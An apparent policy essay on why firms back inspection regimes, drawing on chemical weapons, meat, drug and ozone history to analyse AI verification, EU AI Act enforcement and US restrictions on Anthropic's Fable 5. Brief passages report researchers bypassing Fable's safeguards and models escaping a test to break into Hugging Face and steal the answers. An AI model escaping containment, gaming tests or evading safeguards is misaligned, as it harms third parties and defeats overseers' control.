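In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, and for more spending on chemical warfare. By the late 1980s they were helping diplomats write a treaty that would open their plants to inspectors. The rival explanation is that they wanted to repair their reputation, and they had good reason to distance themselves from nerve gas. Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, contained a toxic dioxin, and its makers settled with veterans in 1984. Monsanto alone paid about $83 million. The industry also had to answer for the toxic waste under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, and for the gas leak at Union Carbide's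 plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people in December 1984.

The timing suggests that concern for reputation, more than the trade penalty, led the industry to support the treaty. Webber said that CMA had worked for the treaty for close to 20 years, and the White House fact sheet said more than a decade. By either account, support began by the mid-1980s, when the United States was among the leaders of the negotiations and its companies had little reason to expect it to stay out of the treaty. The trade penalty became a real threat to them only in 1996, as other countries' ratifications brought the treaty close to taking effect without the United States.

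The industry had also accepted inspection earlier, when it expected to lose more confidential information. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a leader of the industry's work on the treaty, said that companies like his had accepted that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told Helms that later drafting had fixed this problem.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart in a 1990 case, when Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve gas weapons. The company lost a sale and gained no access to a foreign market by refusing. But it was formerly Hooker Chemical, which had buried the waste at Love Canal, so it had an unusually bad reputation to repair.

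Reputation alone cannot explain the industry's support, because a company could have praised a ban on weapons while opposing inspection of its own plants. Webber admitted that CMA had started with many of the same worries as the treaty's opponents. But governments were going to write inspection rules anyway, and by joining in, the industry got high thresholds, a short form and limits on what inspectors could see. Most likely, its bad reputation made open opposition unattractive, and the years of drafting then made inspection cheap enough that even a modest trade penalty was worth lobbying to avoid.

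### American meat and European bans

European governments had put similar pressure on American meatpackers a century earlier. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024). Newman thinks the real aim was to protect European farmers, but Germany did make inspection by the American government a condition for reopening its market.

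The large Chicago packers, Armour, Swift and Morris, hesitated at first because asking for inspection seemed like an admission that their meat was unsafe. In 1884 their lobbyist asked Congress for voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' expense. Congress instead created a Bureau of Animal Industry, which the packers had opposed, to quarantine diseased livestock. The bureau did not get the bans lifted.

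Congress passed its first meat inspection law in August 1890. The Senate's draft put inspectors at the ports and required salted meat to have been in salt for sixty days. Armour's lobbyist persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago, and to require inspection of salted meat only when the importing country requested it. The Chicago Tribune reported that the packers found the result "entirely satisfactory". Germany kept its ban because the law did not provide for inspecting carcasses. In terms of the formula, the packers had reduced c so far that a fell almost to zero.

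In March 1891 Congress tried again with a law that required inspection of export animals before and after slaughter and made inspection optional for meat sold across state lines. Taxpayers paid for the inspections. Newman reports that Germany kept protecting its farmers but other countries lifted their bans, and exports rose from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, puts more weight on American politics. Cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago was displacing local slaughterhouses, and farmers feared the power of the few large companies that bought their animals. Libecap attributes both the 1891 law and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to alarm about the packers. Newman agrees that the local slaughterhouses spread stories about diseased Chicago meat, but argues that the packers turned the resulting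 bills to their own advantage.

The two accounts are compatible, since Libecap explains why Congress was ready to act and Newman explains why the packers went along. The wording of the law suggests that foreign bans influenced its final form more than the wish to protect local butchers did. If Congress had mainly wanted to protect butchers from Chicago beef, it would have required inspection of meat crossing state lines, because that trade was taking their customers.

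Inspection cost the packers more than they expected. When inspectors condemned a diseased animal, the packer bore the loss, while smaller firms without inspectors could sell meat from such animals freely. Some Chicago packers secretly sold condemned meat in the United States until Congress set penalties for it in 1895.

By 1906 the pressure came from American consumers. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge wrote a bill that made inspection compulsory for interstate meat and made the packers pay for it. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". Their allies in the House restored public funding. The amended bill, which became law that June, also brought smaller interstate packers under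 inspection, as Wilson had asked. The historian Gabriel Kolko concluded that the large packers had welcomed regulation as a burden on small competitors. Newman shares Kolko's dislike of the law but finds that the packers fought a hostile bill and supported it only after rewriting it.

With Europe closed to them in 1884, the packers offered to pay for inspection. In 1906, with exports at $115 million, they fought to make taxpayers pay. Inspection would have cost them more in 1906 because it also covered domestic sales, but they had much less foreign trade to win back. The new law didn't help exports, which fell to $68 million by 1914. Newman blames *The Jungle*, but one novel seems insufficient to explain an eight-year decline.

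### Europe's power over AI models

The European Union could now shut an AI developer out of its market, roughly as Germany shut out American pork. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

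The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the AI Office's powers. The office can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* also reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

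Europeans can still buy models that no inspector has approved, although a developer must notify the Commission when it is building one of the most advanced models. Germany kept American pork out until it was satisfied with the inspection, whereas the AI Office has to find a problem first and then decide to act. The office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

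A fine is probably a more believable threat than exclusion from the market, because the Commission can impose one without taking a popular model away from European users. For a developer with a 30 percent profit margin, a fine of 3 percent of turnover equals a year's profit from a market that supplies a tenth of its sales.

European pressure also gives developers little reason to support verification in the United States. The chemical treaty's penalties depended on whether a country had joined, so CMA needed the Senate to ratify it. The AI Act applies to each company separately, so a developer can satisfy the Commission on its own and gains no European sales if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act. Neither of the Commission's notices offers credit for an American audit, so a developer might have to pay for two inspections. Developers do have a weaker reason to support an American rule, since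 one similar to Europe's would be cheaper to meet for a company that has already prepared its records for Brussels.

### Government purchasing

A government can also make inspection a condition of its own purchases, without regulating anyone else. The US government does this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, under which federal agencies generally buy cloud services only from suppliers that have passed an independent security assessment. This is the closest existing example of a closed market for AI, since developers sell most of their models as cloud services. But the assessors check how well a service protects government data, so a model that is very good at helping someone design a weapon could still pass.

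The US government has used its buying power against a frontier developer in a dispute that was not about inspection. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not have avoided the label by accepting more inspection. A developer that sees purchasing decisions depend on such disputes has less reason to expect a good audit to secure its contracts.

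Purchasing rules also affect only companies that want the government's business. Bove says Anthropic relies heavily on federal contracts, so a strict condition would matter to it. A developer that sells mainly to consumers could ignore the same condition, unless private customers started asking for the certificate too.

### The order against Fable

In June 2026 the US government closed a market far more completely than Europe has. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the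 company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including letting officials test models relevant to national security before general release.

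Anthropic regained its market partly by accepting more inspection, but the government had not excluded Fable for being uninspected. No published rule specified which test the model had failed or what result would lift the exclusion, and competing models stayed on sale whether or not anyone had checked them. Anthropic says that every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several weaker Anthropic models, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. OpenAI faced milder pressure of the same kind. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

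An unpredictable closure can still make a developer want a rule. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic called for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers", as one would expect from a company that had just lost 19 days of sales while its rivals kept selling. But the order mainly gave Anthropic a reason to want fair procedure, which the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders would provide whether or not the bill also required audits.

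The order may also have made outside testing less attractive to developers. An outsider's finding led to the shutdown, and nobody had said in advance how serious a finding had to be to justify one. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to keep independent researchers away from its models, or at least to control what they publish.

### What would make a closure credible

For market access to drive verification, a government would need to keep unverified models off the market by default. An executive order from early June 2026 is a possible starting point in American policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order asks developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, but they can decline. If release depended on that review, with a published standard and a deadline for the reviewers,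 developers that refused inspection would lose sales. The government would also need enough reviewers, since a backlog would keep out even developers willing to be inspected.

A harder problem is that European buyers depend on American models. Germans could buy German pork instead of American, and members of the chemical treaty could buy from one another. No European model is as capable as the best American ones, so banning a leading model would hurt European businesses as well as its developer. The threat of a ban is credible if one company refuses inspection while its competitors accept, because customers can switch. If all the leading developers refused together, the Commission would probably not carry out the threat.

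A regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a model it runs on its own servers, but has much less control over a model that anyone can download and copy. Closing the market to uninspected developers would therefore burden the two kinds of developer unequally.

To make American developers want an American law, Europe would have to tie market access to such a law, much as the chemical treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances tied trade to membership. The Commission could, for example, accept reports from assessors licensed under US federal law and keep other American models off the market until its own staff had examined them. Because only a small staff in Brussels would do those examinations, developers would have much the same reason to lobby Congress as the chemical exporters had in 1997.

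## Buyers who cannot judge safety for themselves

Ordinary buyers who distrust what they cannot check can also punish uninspected producers, even if no government closes a market. The economist George Akerlof explained how this distrust hurts good producers in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" (American slang for bad cars). The seller of a used car knows whether it is sound but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that fits the average car. That is less than a sound car is worth, so some owners of sound cars do not sell. The average car on offer then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more sound cars leave the market.

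Suppose half the makers of a medicine are careful and half are careless. A careful maker spends $80 on a batch that would be worth $100 to a buyer who knew how it was made. A careless maker spends $30 on a batch worth $40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart pay the average, $70, so careful makers lose $10 a batch and stop producing. Once buyers realise only careless makers are left, the price falls to $40.

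Now suppose a laboratory that buyers trust charges $5 to certify a careful batch and refuses to certify careless ones. Certified batches sell for $100, which leaves the careful maker a profit of $15. The maker would have paid up to $20 for the certificate.

Certification can work without a law, because once some makers have certificates, buyers assume the worst about a product without one. A law that held every maker to the careful standard could even hurt the careful maker, since competition could push the price down from $100 towards the $85 it costs to produce a certified batch. Akerlof's argument therefore explains why a careful maker would want a certificate, but not why it would want its competitors to be required to have one.

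Binding verification helps when voluntary certification breaks down. Careless makers can set up a lax certifier with a similar-looking seal, or drop out of the scheme after a bad result. Buyers may trust only an inspector who can enter a factory without the owner's consent. Some people, such as patients in an emergency, have no chance to look for a seal.

### Vaccines, whiskey and patent medicines

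Vaccines fit the argument well, since doctors could not see whether a vial was contaminated with tetanus. In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died of tetanus from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin, and nine in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. The Biologics Control Act of 1902 required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a federal licence to sell across state lines. Inspectors could enter a plant at any reasonable hour, and each package had to carry the maker's licence number and an expiry date.

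Historians usually count large makers such as Parke-Davis and H. K. Mulford among the law's supporters. The licence number showed any doctor that they had passed inspection. A private seal would have protected fewer children, because many cities required vaccination for school and parents rarely chose the brand. But licensing also threatened small makers that could not pass an inspection, so the large makers could have supported the law for the certification, for the reduced competition, or for both.

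A more mixed coalition backed the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) compares three explanations for the law. The first is Akerlof's problem, in which buyers cannot judge quality. Shoppers could not detect cottonseed oil in lard or margarine in butter, and as one congressman put it in the 1880s, "scientific inspection is beyond the reach of the ordinary consumer". The second is that producers wanted to handicap cheaper rivals. The third is that ambitious officials and sensational journalists stirred up demand for the law.

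Law and Libecap tested these on two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to consider a similar bill and one in February 1906 on the bill that passed. They estimated how senators' votes varied with the interests in their states. Between the votes, *Collier's* magazine exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies advertised directly to the public.

| Interest in the senator's state | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
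|---|---|---|
| Straight whiskey distillers | More likely to vote yes | More likely to vote yes |
| Makers of cheaper blended whiskey | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Patent medicine makers | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Doctors, who competed with patent medicines | No clear effect | More likely |
| Women's temperance campaigners | No clear effect | More likely |

They concluded that no single explanation was enough. Producers and reformers had blocked one another for years, until the press made opposition too damaging. The votes are weaker evidence of the press's influence than the table suggests. The Senate passed the bill 63 to 4, yet 29 percent of senators in the study's data did not vote yes. Most of them must not have voted at all, so the 1906 results partly reflect who turned up. By then, President Theodore Roosevelt was also pressing Republicans to support the bill.

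The producers who wanted the law sold the more expensive whiskey, as Akerlof would predict, but it was not clearly safer. Distillers of straight and blended whiskey each called the other's product impure. Akerlof's argument applies only if the products really differ in quality, but a distiller can want to handicap a cheaper competitor even if the two products are equally good.

Enforcement disappointed most of the coalition. According to Law and Libecap, the government's Bureau of Chemistry was small and struggled to win in court, especially after a 1912 amendment required it to prove fraud. It never controlled the patent medicines that had alarmed the public. It did better when it offered certification and technical advice to food companies that wanted to improve, so the part of the law that worked best was close to a voluntary certificate.

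### Generic drugs and foreign factories

In 2012 makers of generic drugs agreed to pay for more inspection, largely because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected American factories more often than foreign ones. The law required the FDA to inspect American drug factories every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. Congress's audit office, GAO, estimated in 2008 that the agency would need more than 13 years to visit every foreign plant once, compared with 2.7 years for American plants. By 2009 the foreign figure had fallen to about nine years. For China it was still 18 years, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA may never have inspected 88 per cent of Chinese sites* (2010).

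Heather Bresch, chief executive of the American generics company Mylan, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in February 2012 that this gave manufacturers "a perverse incentive" to move jobs abroad. In a statement about the testimony, Mylan (2012) cited an estimate that meeting quality rules made up about a quarter of a drugmaker's operating costs. Mylan could hardly recover that through higher prices, because pharmacists treat generic versions of a drug as interchangeable and patients don't know which factories were inspected last year.

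Under the agreement, the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA), the industry would pay $299 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for five years. FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Act Program Performance Goals and Procedures* put this at less than ten cents per generic prescription. About 70 percent of the money would come from fees on factories and the rest from fees on applications. In return, FDA promised to inspect factories every two years, with adjustments for risk, and to inspect foreign and American factories equally often by fiscal 2017.

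Generic drug makers also wanted faster approvals, probably at least as much as they wanted equal inspection. Gaugh (2012), in *FDA User Fee Agreements*, testified for their association that more than 2,700 applications were waiting and that approval took over 30 months on average. The FDA promised to review 90 percent of new applications within ten months by the fifth year of the agreement. An overdue inspection could delay an approval, so even companies with foreign factories had reason to want inspections. Brand-name drug companies, by contrast, resisted inspection under a proposed bioweapons agreement that offered them no approvals in return.

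Woodcock (2018), in *Generic Drug User Fee Act Reauthorization (GDUFA II)*, told Congress on behalf of the FDA that the agency had achieved "risk-based inspection parity". This meant choosing plants to inspect by risk, wherever they were, rather than inspecting American and foreign plants equally often. The 2012 legislation had required this approach and abolished the two-year inspection rule for American plants.

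The table compares GAO's inspection counts for 2009 with recent counts from FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Gaugh drew the earlier coverage rates from the same GAO report, and the 2024 rates use the number of sites in RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick*.

| Fiscal year | US inspections | Foreign inspections | Per 100 US sites | Per 100 foreign sites |
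|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,015 | 424 | About 40 | 11 |
| 2024 | 432 | 540 | 23 | 20 |
| 2025 | 702 | 546 | 21, or up to 42 without medical-gas plants | 21 |

By 2024 the gap had almost closed, but much of that came from inspecting American plants less. Both groups were inspected far less than once every two years, which would be 50 inspections per 100 sites a year. These figures cover all drug factories, not only those making generics, so they are an imperfect test of the promise. The 2025 figures are harder to interpret because the FDA began counting 1,698 American plants that make medical gases, such as oxygen. If few of the 702 inspections were at those plants, other American factories were again inspected about twice as often as foreign ones.

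Staffing is part of the problem. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that the FDA did 36 percent fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because investigators were leaving faster than it could replace them. The FDA also inspects foreign plants differently. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *Makary lauds user fees as FDA begins GDUFA IV reauthorization* said that the agency typically announces foreign visits in advance because of visas, safety and other governments' sovereignty. In October slides, Sweeney (2025) still described parity between foreign and domestic inspections as an aim, to be reached through more unannounced visits abroad. In 2025 the FDA gave its worst grade to 8 percent of the Chinese plants it inspected and 21.6 percent of the American ones. Chinese plants may be better run, but advance notice also gives them time to clean up before an inspection.

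Some American companies regretted losing FDA inspections. Woodcock reported that American makers of active ingredients had trouble exporting under the risk-based system, apparently because foreign regulators expected a recent FDA inspection. The fee programme expires in September 2027, and *GDUFA IV* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency has published proposed terms for its successor. The FDA document's contents list includes a section on requests for surveillance inspections of domestic plants. A company's regret at losing inspections is good evidence that a certificate has value, though here it was mainly other governments that relied on the inspections.

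### What AI customers and insurers ask for

AI customers, like Akerlof's car buyers, cannot fully judge the quality of what they are buying. A company can test whether a model writes good code, but not whether the developer would notice the model misbehaving during training. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that outsiders cannot independently tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. Both have a stake in the argument, since Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and Hadfield developed the idea behind them.

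Business customers ask AI suppliers for outside assessments. They commonly want a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a supplier protects data, and some look for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained that certification in January 2025. Like FedRAMP assessments, both mostly cover problems that would hurt the customer, not catastrophic risk.

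Insurance follows the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors, and that cyber insurers have extended their policies to security failures caused by AI. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, so a good assessment would save the policyholder money. But Freedman and Hadfield say insurers still lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk.

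There is little public evidence on how much a safety assessment adds to a developer's sales, but a small increase would cover its cost. If a thorough audit costs $10 million a year and the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, the audit pays for itself by bringing in an extra $20 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales. Developers could commission such audits now, yet Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels. Either customers don't care enough to pay for more thorough audits, or no verifier is well enough known for its approval to increase sales.

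A licensing law would help settle which it is. If the missing seal is the problem, large customers would probably start asking for IVO reports even from developers too small for the law to cover. But they would need to be able to read the reports. Anthropic's June framework would have evaluators publish their reviews, which could help a careful developer win business in a way that a report seen only by the government could not.

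### Harm to people who are not customers

Even perfectly informed customers would pay only for safety that benefits them. Weil objects to IVOs mainly because developers would choose and pay them, but he also argues that customer demand is too weak because much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, a tenth of which would fall on customers. Customers would pay at most $10 million for it, so a developer that relied on their demand would leave it out. A certificate wouldn't change this, because these customers are already fully informed.

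The hacking incidents of July 2026 were of this kind, because none of the victims was harmed as the buyer of a badly made product. According to Freedman and Hadfield, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, and Anthropic found that its models had entered three outside companies months earlier.

Weil partly answers his own objection by pointing out that tighter security, better containment and closer monitoring reduce both everyday and catastrophic losses. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants all three. But safeguards against biological weapons do almost nothing for a paying customer, and they annoy biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer. Customer demand may therefore push developers towards weaker safeguards against that risk.

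Supporters of private verification often cite UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test them, and Weil thinks this works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it would injure. UL's origins are a more useful precedent for AI, since electrical fires also spread to the neighbours. Fire insurers backed the laboratory's founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned, whoever had bought the faulty wiring. They could also refuse to cover a building with untested equipment. Later, local electrical codes and workplace safety rules required tested products in many settings, so UL's success never depended on customer choice alone.

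Cyber insurers resemble those fire insurers in that they will pay when an AI system attacks a company they cover. But they have much less leverage, because a fire insurer could make its client replace the wiring, while a cyber insurer's client cannot fix a model that belongs to someone else.

Weil would supply the missing leverage by legally requiring developers to carry insurance against the harm they do to others. An insurer would then have its own money at stake and could demand an assessment before offering cover. Developers would have reason to want a rigorous verifier, since a convincing report would lower their premiums. Weil acknowledges that this works only for losses an insurer can pay. An insurer with $5 billion in capital loses the same $5 billion whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so the premium gives a developer no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

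## Raising rivals' costs and selling the substitute

A leading firm may also want its competitors inspected because inspection will cost them more than it costs the leader. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that raising competitors' costs is often safer than predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. Rivals with higher costs cut their output, so the price rises at once and the company doesn't have to lose money first. It can gain even if no rival goes bankrupt. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out competitors while costing the leader almost nothing.

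In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small competitors follow it. The dominant firm gains from a rule that raises the price it can get for its current output by more than it raises its average cost. How far the price rises depends on how much the rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and on how easily customers can do without the product. If customers would all leave if the price rose at all, the dominant firm gains nothing, however much its competitors' costs rise.

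### When the leader gains

The arithmetic is easier with just two firms, a leader and a rival, that make the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, taking the other's output as given. Let the leader make x units at a cost of c each, and the rival y units at a cost of d each. The leader's profit is (100 − x − y − c)x, which is highest when 100 − 2x − y − c = 0. By the same reasoning, the rival chooses y so that 100 − x − 2y − d = 0. Solving the two equations together gives

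x = (100 − 2c + d)/3

At that output the leader earns a margin of x on each unit, so its profit is x². If both firms have a unit cost of 40, each makes 20 units and earns 400.

Suppose an inspection rule adds 2 to the leader's unit cost and 8 to the rival's. The table's last column shows what happens if the rule exempts the rival.

| | No rule | Rule covers both | Rule exempts the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
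| Leader's unit cost | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Rival's unit cost | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| Price | 60 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| Leader's profit | 400 | 455 | 348 |
| Rival's profit | 400 | 235 | 427 |

When the rule covers both firms, the leader earns more than it did with no rule, so it should support inspection even if no stricter law is coming. Customers pay for part of this gain through the higher price, and the rival pays for the rest. The two firms' combined profit falls from 800 to 690, which is one reason a trade association might oppose a rule that its largest member wants.

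A rule that adds a to the leader's unit cost and b to the rival's changes the leader's output by (b − 2a)/3. The leader therefore gains only if b is more than twice a. A rule that adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 5 to the rival's hurts the rival more, but still leaves the leader worse off. The factor of two is specific to this two-firm example. With five firms, the leader gains if its competitors' costs rise on average by more than 1.25 times its own.

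But inspection often adds a fixed cost, which a firm pays however much it sells. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs. Unlike a variable cost, a fixed cost doesn't change how much a firm wants to sell if it stays in business, so the price stays the same and both firms pay. The leader gains only if the cost drives a rival out or keeps a new one from entering.

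Suppose the rival is less efficient, with a unit cost of 60 against the leader's 40. Without an audit requirement, the leader earns 711 and the rival 44. An audit that costs each firm 40 leaves the rival in business with a profit of 4 and makes the leader 40 worse off. If the audit costs 50, the rival closes, and the leader, as the only seller, earns 850 after paying for its own audit. A leader that hopes to use audits against its competitors therefore needs audits expensive enough to drive them out of business.

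### American workplace and environmental rules

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for this effect in American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were both new. They measured the burden of workplace safety rules by the fines OSHA imposed, and the burden of environmental rules by each industry's spending on running pollution controls. They then estimated how these burdens affected wages and profits in different kinds of industry.

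They expected large firms to gain on smaller ones because a large firm can spread compliance costs over more output. They expected unionised firms to gain because unions had already made them install safety measures that their competitors lacked. They also expected firms in the North and Midwest to gain on those in the South and West, partly because the EPA held new plants to tighter standards than old ones.

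The profit results only partly supported this. Regulation seemed to lower profits in the average industry and raise them in industries that were heavily unionised or concentrated in the North and Midwest. Larger plant size helped much less. Its advantage stopped growing at about 205 workers, and even the industries with the largest plants lost profit overall if they were otherwise average.

Size mattered more for wages, which rose with regulation in industries with large plants. Bartel and Thomas trust the wage results more than the profit results, because their measure of profit included expenses that they could not fully remove. They suggest that workers may have captured most of the gains. If so, the rules favoured large firms, but their owners had less reason to lobby for the rules.

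The study compares whole industries, so it can only suggest that money moved from small firms to large ones within an industry. Bartel and Thomas also did not weigh the costs of the rules against the injuries and pollution they prevented, so the study doesn't show that the rules were bad, though the word "predation" implies it. The result about unions is probably the most useful for AI, because it suggests that a firm that already does what a rule requires gains more from the rule than a firm that is merely big.

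### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the best-known example of a company that gained from restrictions on its own product. It sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the name Freon for use in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. By the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

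In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which blocks dangerous ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It helped pay for the research but fought restrictions, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

DuPont's customers began giving up CFCs before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in spray cans, and other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. After the federal government banned most aerosol uses, American manufacturers had more capacity than they could use, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European manufacturers kept selling to aerosol companies because their governments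 had rejected the American approach, so DuPont had seen a rule put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists identified several, but all were too toxic or expensive to compete. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually a complete ban, and DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist. New scientific reports then lowered the predicted damage to the ozone layer, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes.

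In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which was thinning much faster than anyone had predicted. The next year the EPA said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Two DuPont scientists calculated that growing production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits, and restarted the research that year.

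DuPont supported limits on CFCs before it supported a ban. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required members to halve their CFC production by about the end of the century. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still told senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

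### Profit, science and the threat of American rules

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was DuPont's main motive. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, so only a few large companies could compete. Customers would grumble but pay, since the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But they would not pay voluntarily while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price.

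This explains why DuPont could tolerate a phase-out, but it doesn't fit the timing very well. By 1980 DuPont's margins were already thin, its scientists had found possible substitutes, and the EPA was proposing a ban. A company that wanted to force customers onto a more expensive product should have been tempted to support the ban, but DuPont fought it and then abandoned its research on substitutes. An American ban would admittedly have been less attractive than a global one, because European manufacturers could have kept selling CFCs elsewhere.

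DuPont said it followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that during the week of the 1988 decision nobody discussed how it would affect the business's finances. That may be true, but only because the company had settled the commercial question two years earlier. New evidence explains the timing of DuPont's two shifts better than profit does, since both came soon after new evidence appeared. But other manufacturers had the same evidence and drew different conclusions. European companies accepted limits in 1987 only if output could keep growing, and Falkner reports that the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

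DuPont also faced a threat of strict domestic rules that European producers did not. The environmental manager of its Freon division and the director of the industry alliance both believed that such rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. American producers would then have lost sales while European producers kept theirs, as happened in the 1970s. An international treaty would be slower and would bind everyone. DuPont's support depended partly on American officials making sure that the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage.

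The threat of American rules is probably the best explanation for 1986. The ozone hole made the threat believable, and the substitutes meant that firms had less to lose by giving in. In the inequality for a firm's choice, q rose sharply while the gap between N and V had already narrowed. DuPont could hardly have been sure of a profit. It had made only limited progress on substitutes, though its European rivals suspected a secret breakthrough. Falkner says many observers thought it was gambling on its ability to develop substitutes before anyone else.

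DuPont's gamble was less profitable than is usually claimed. Electronics companies, the most profitable remaining customers for CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall from higher CFC prices. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, but in 1990 Congress limited those too.

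### A ban without inspectors

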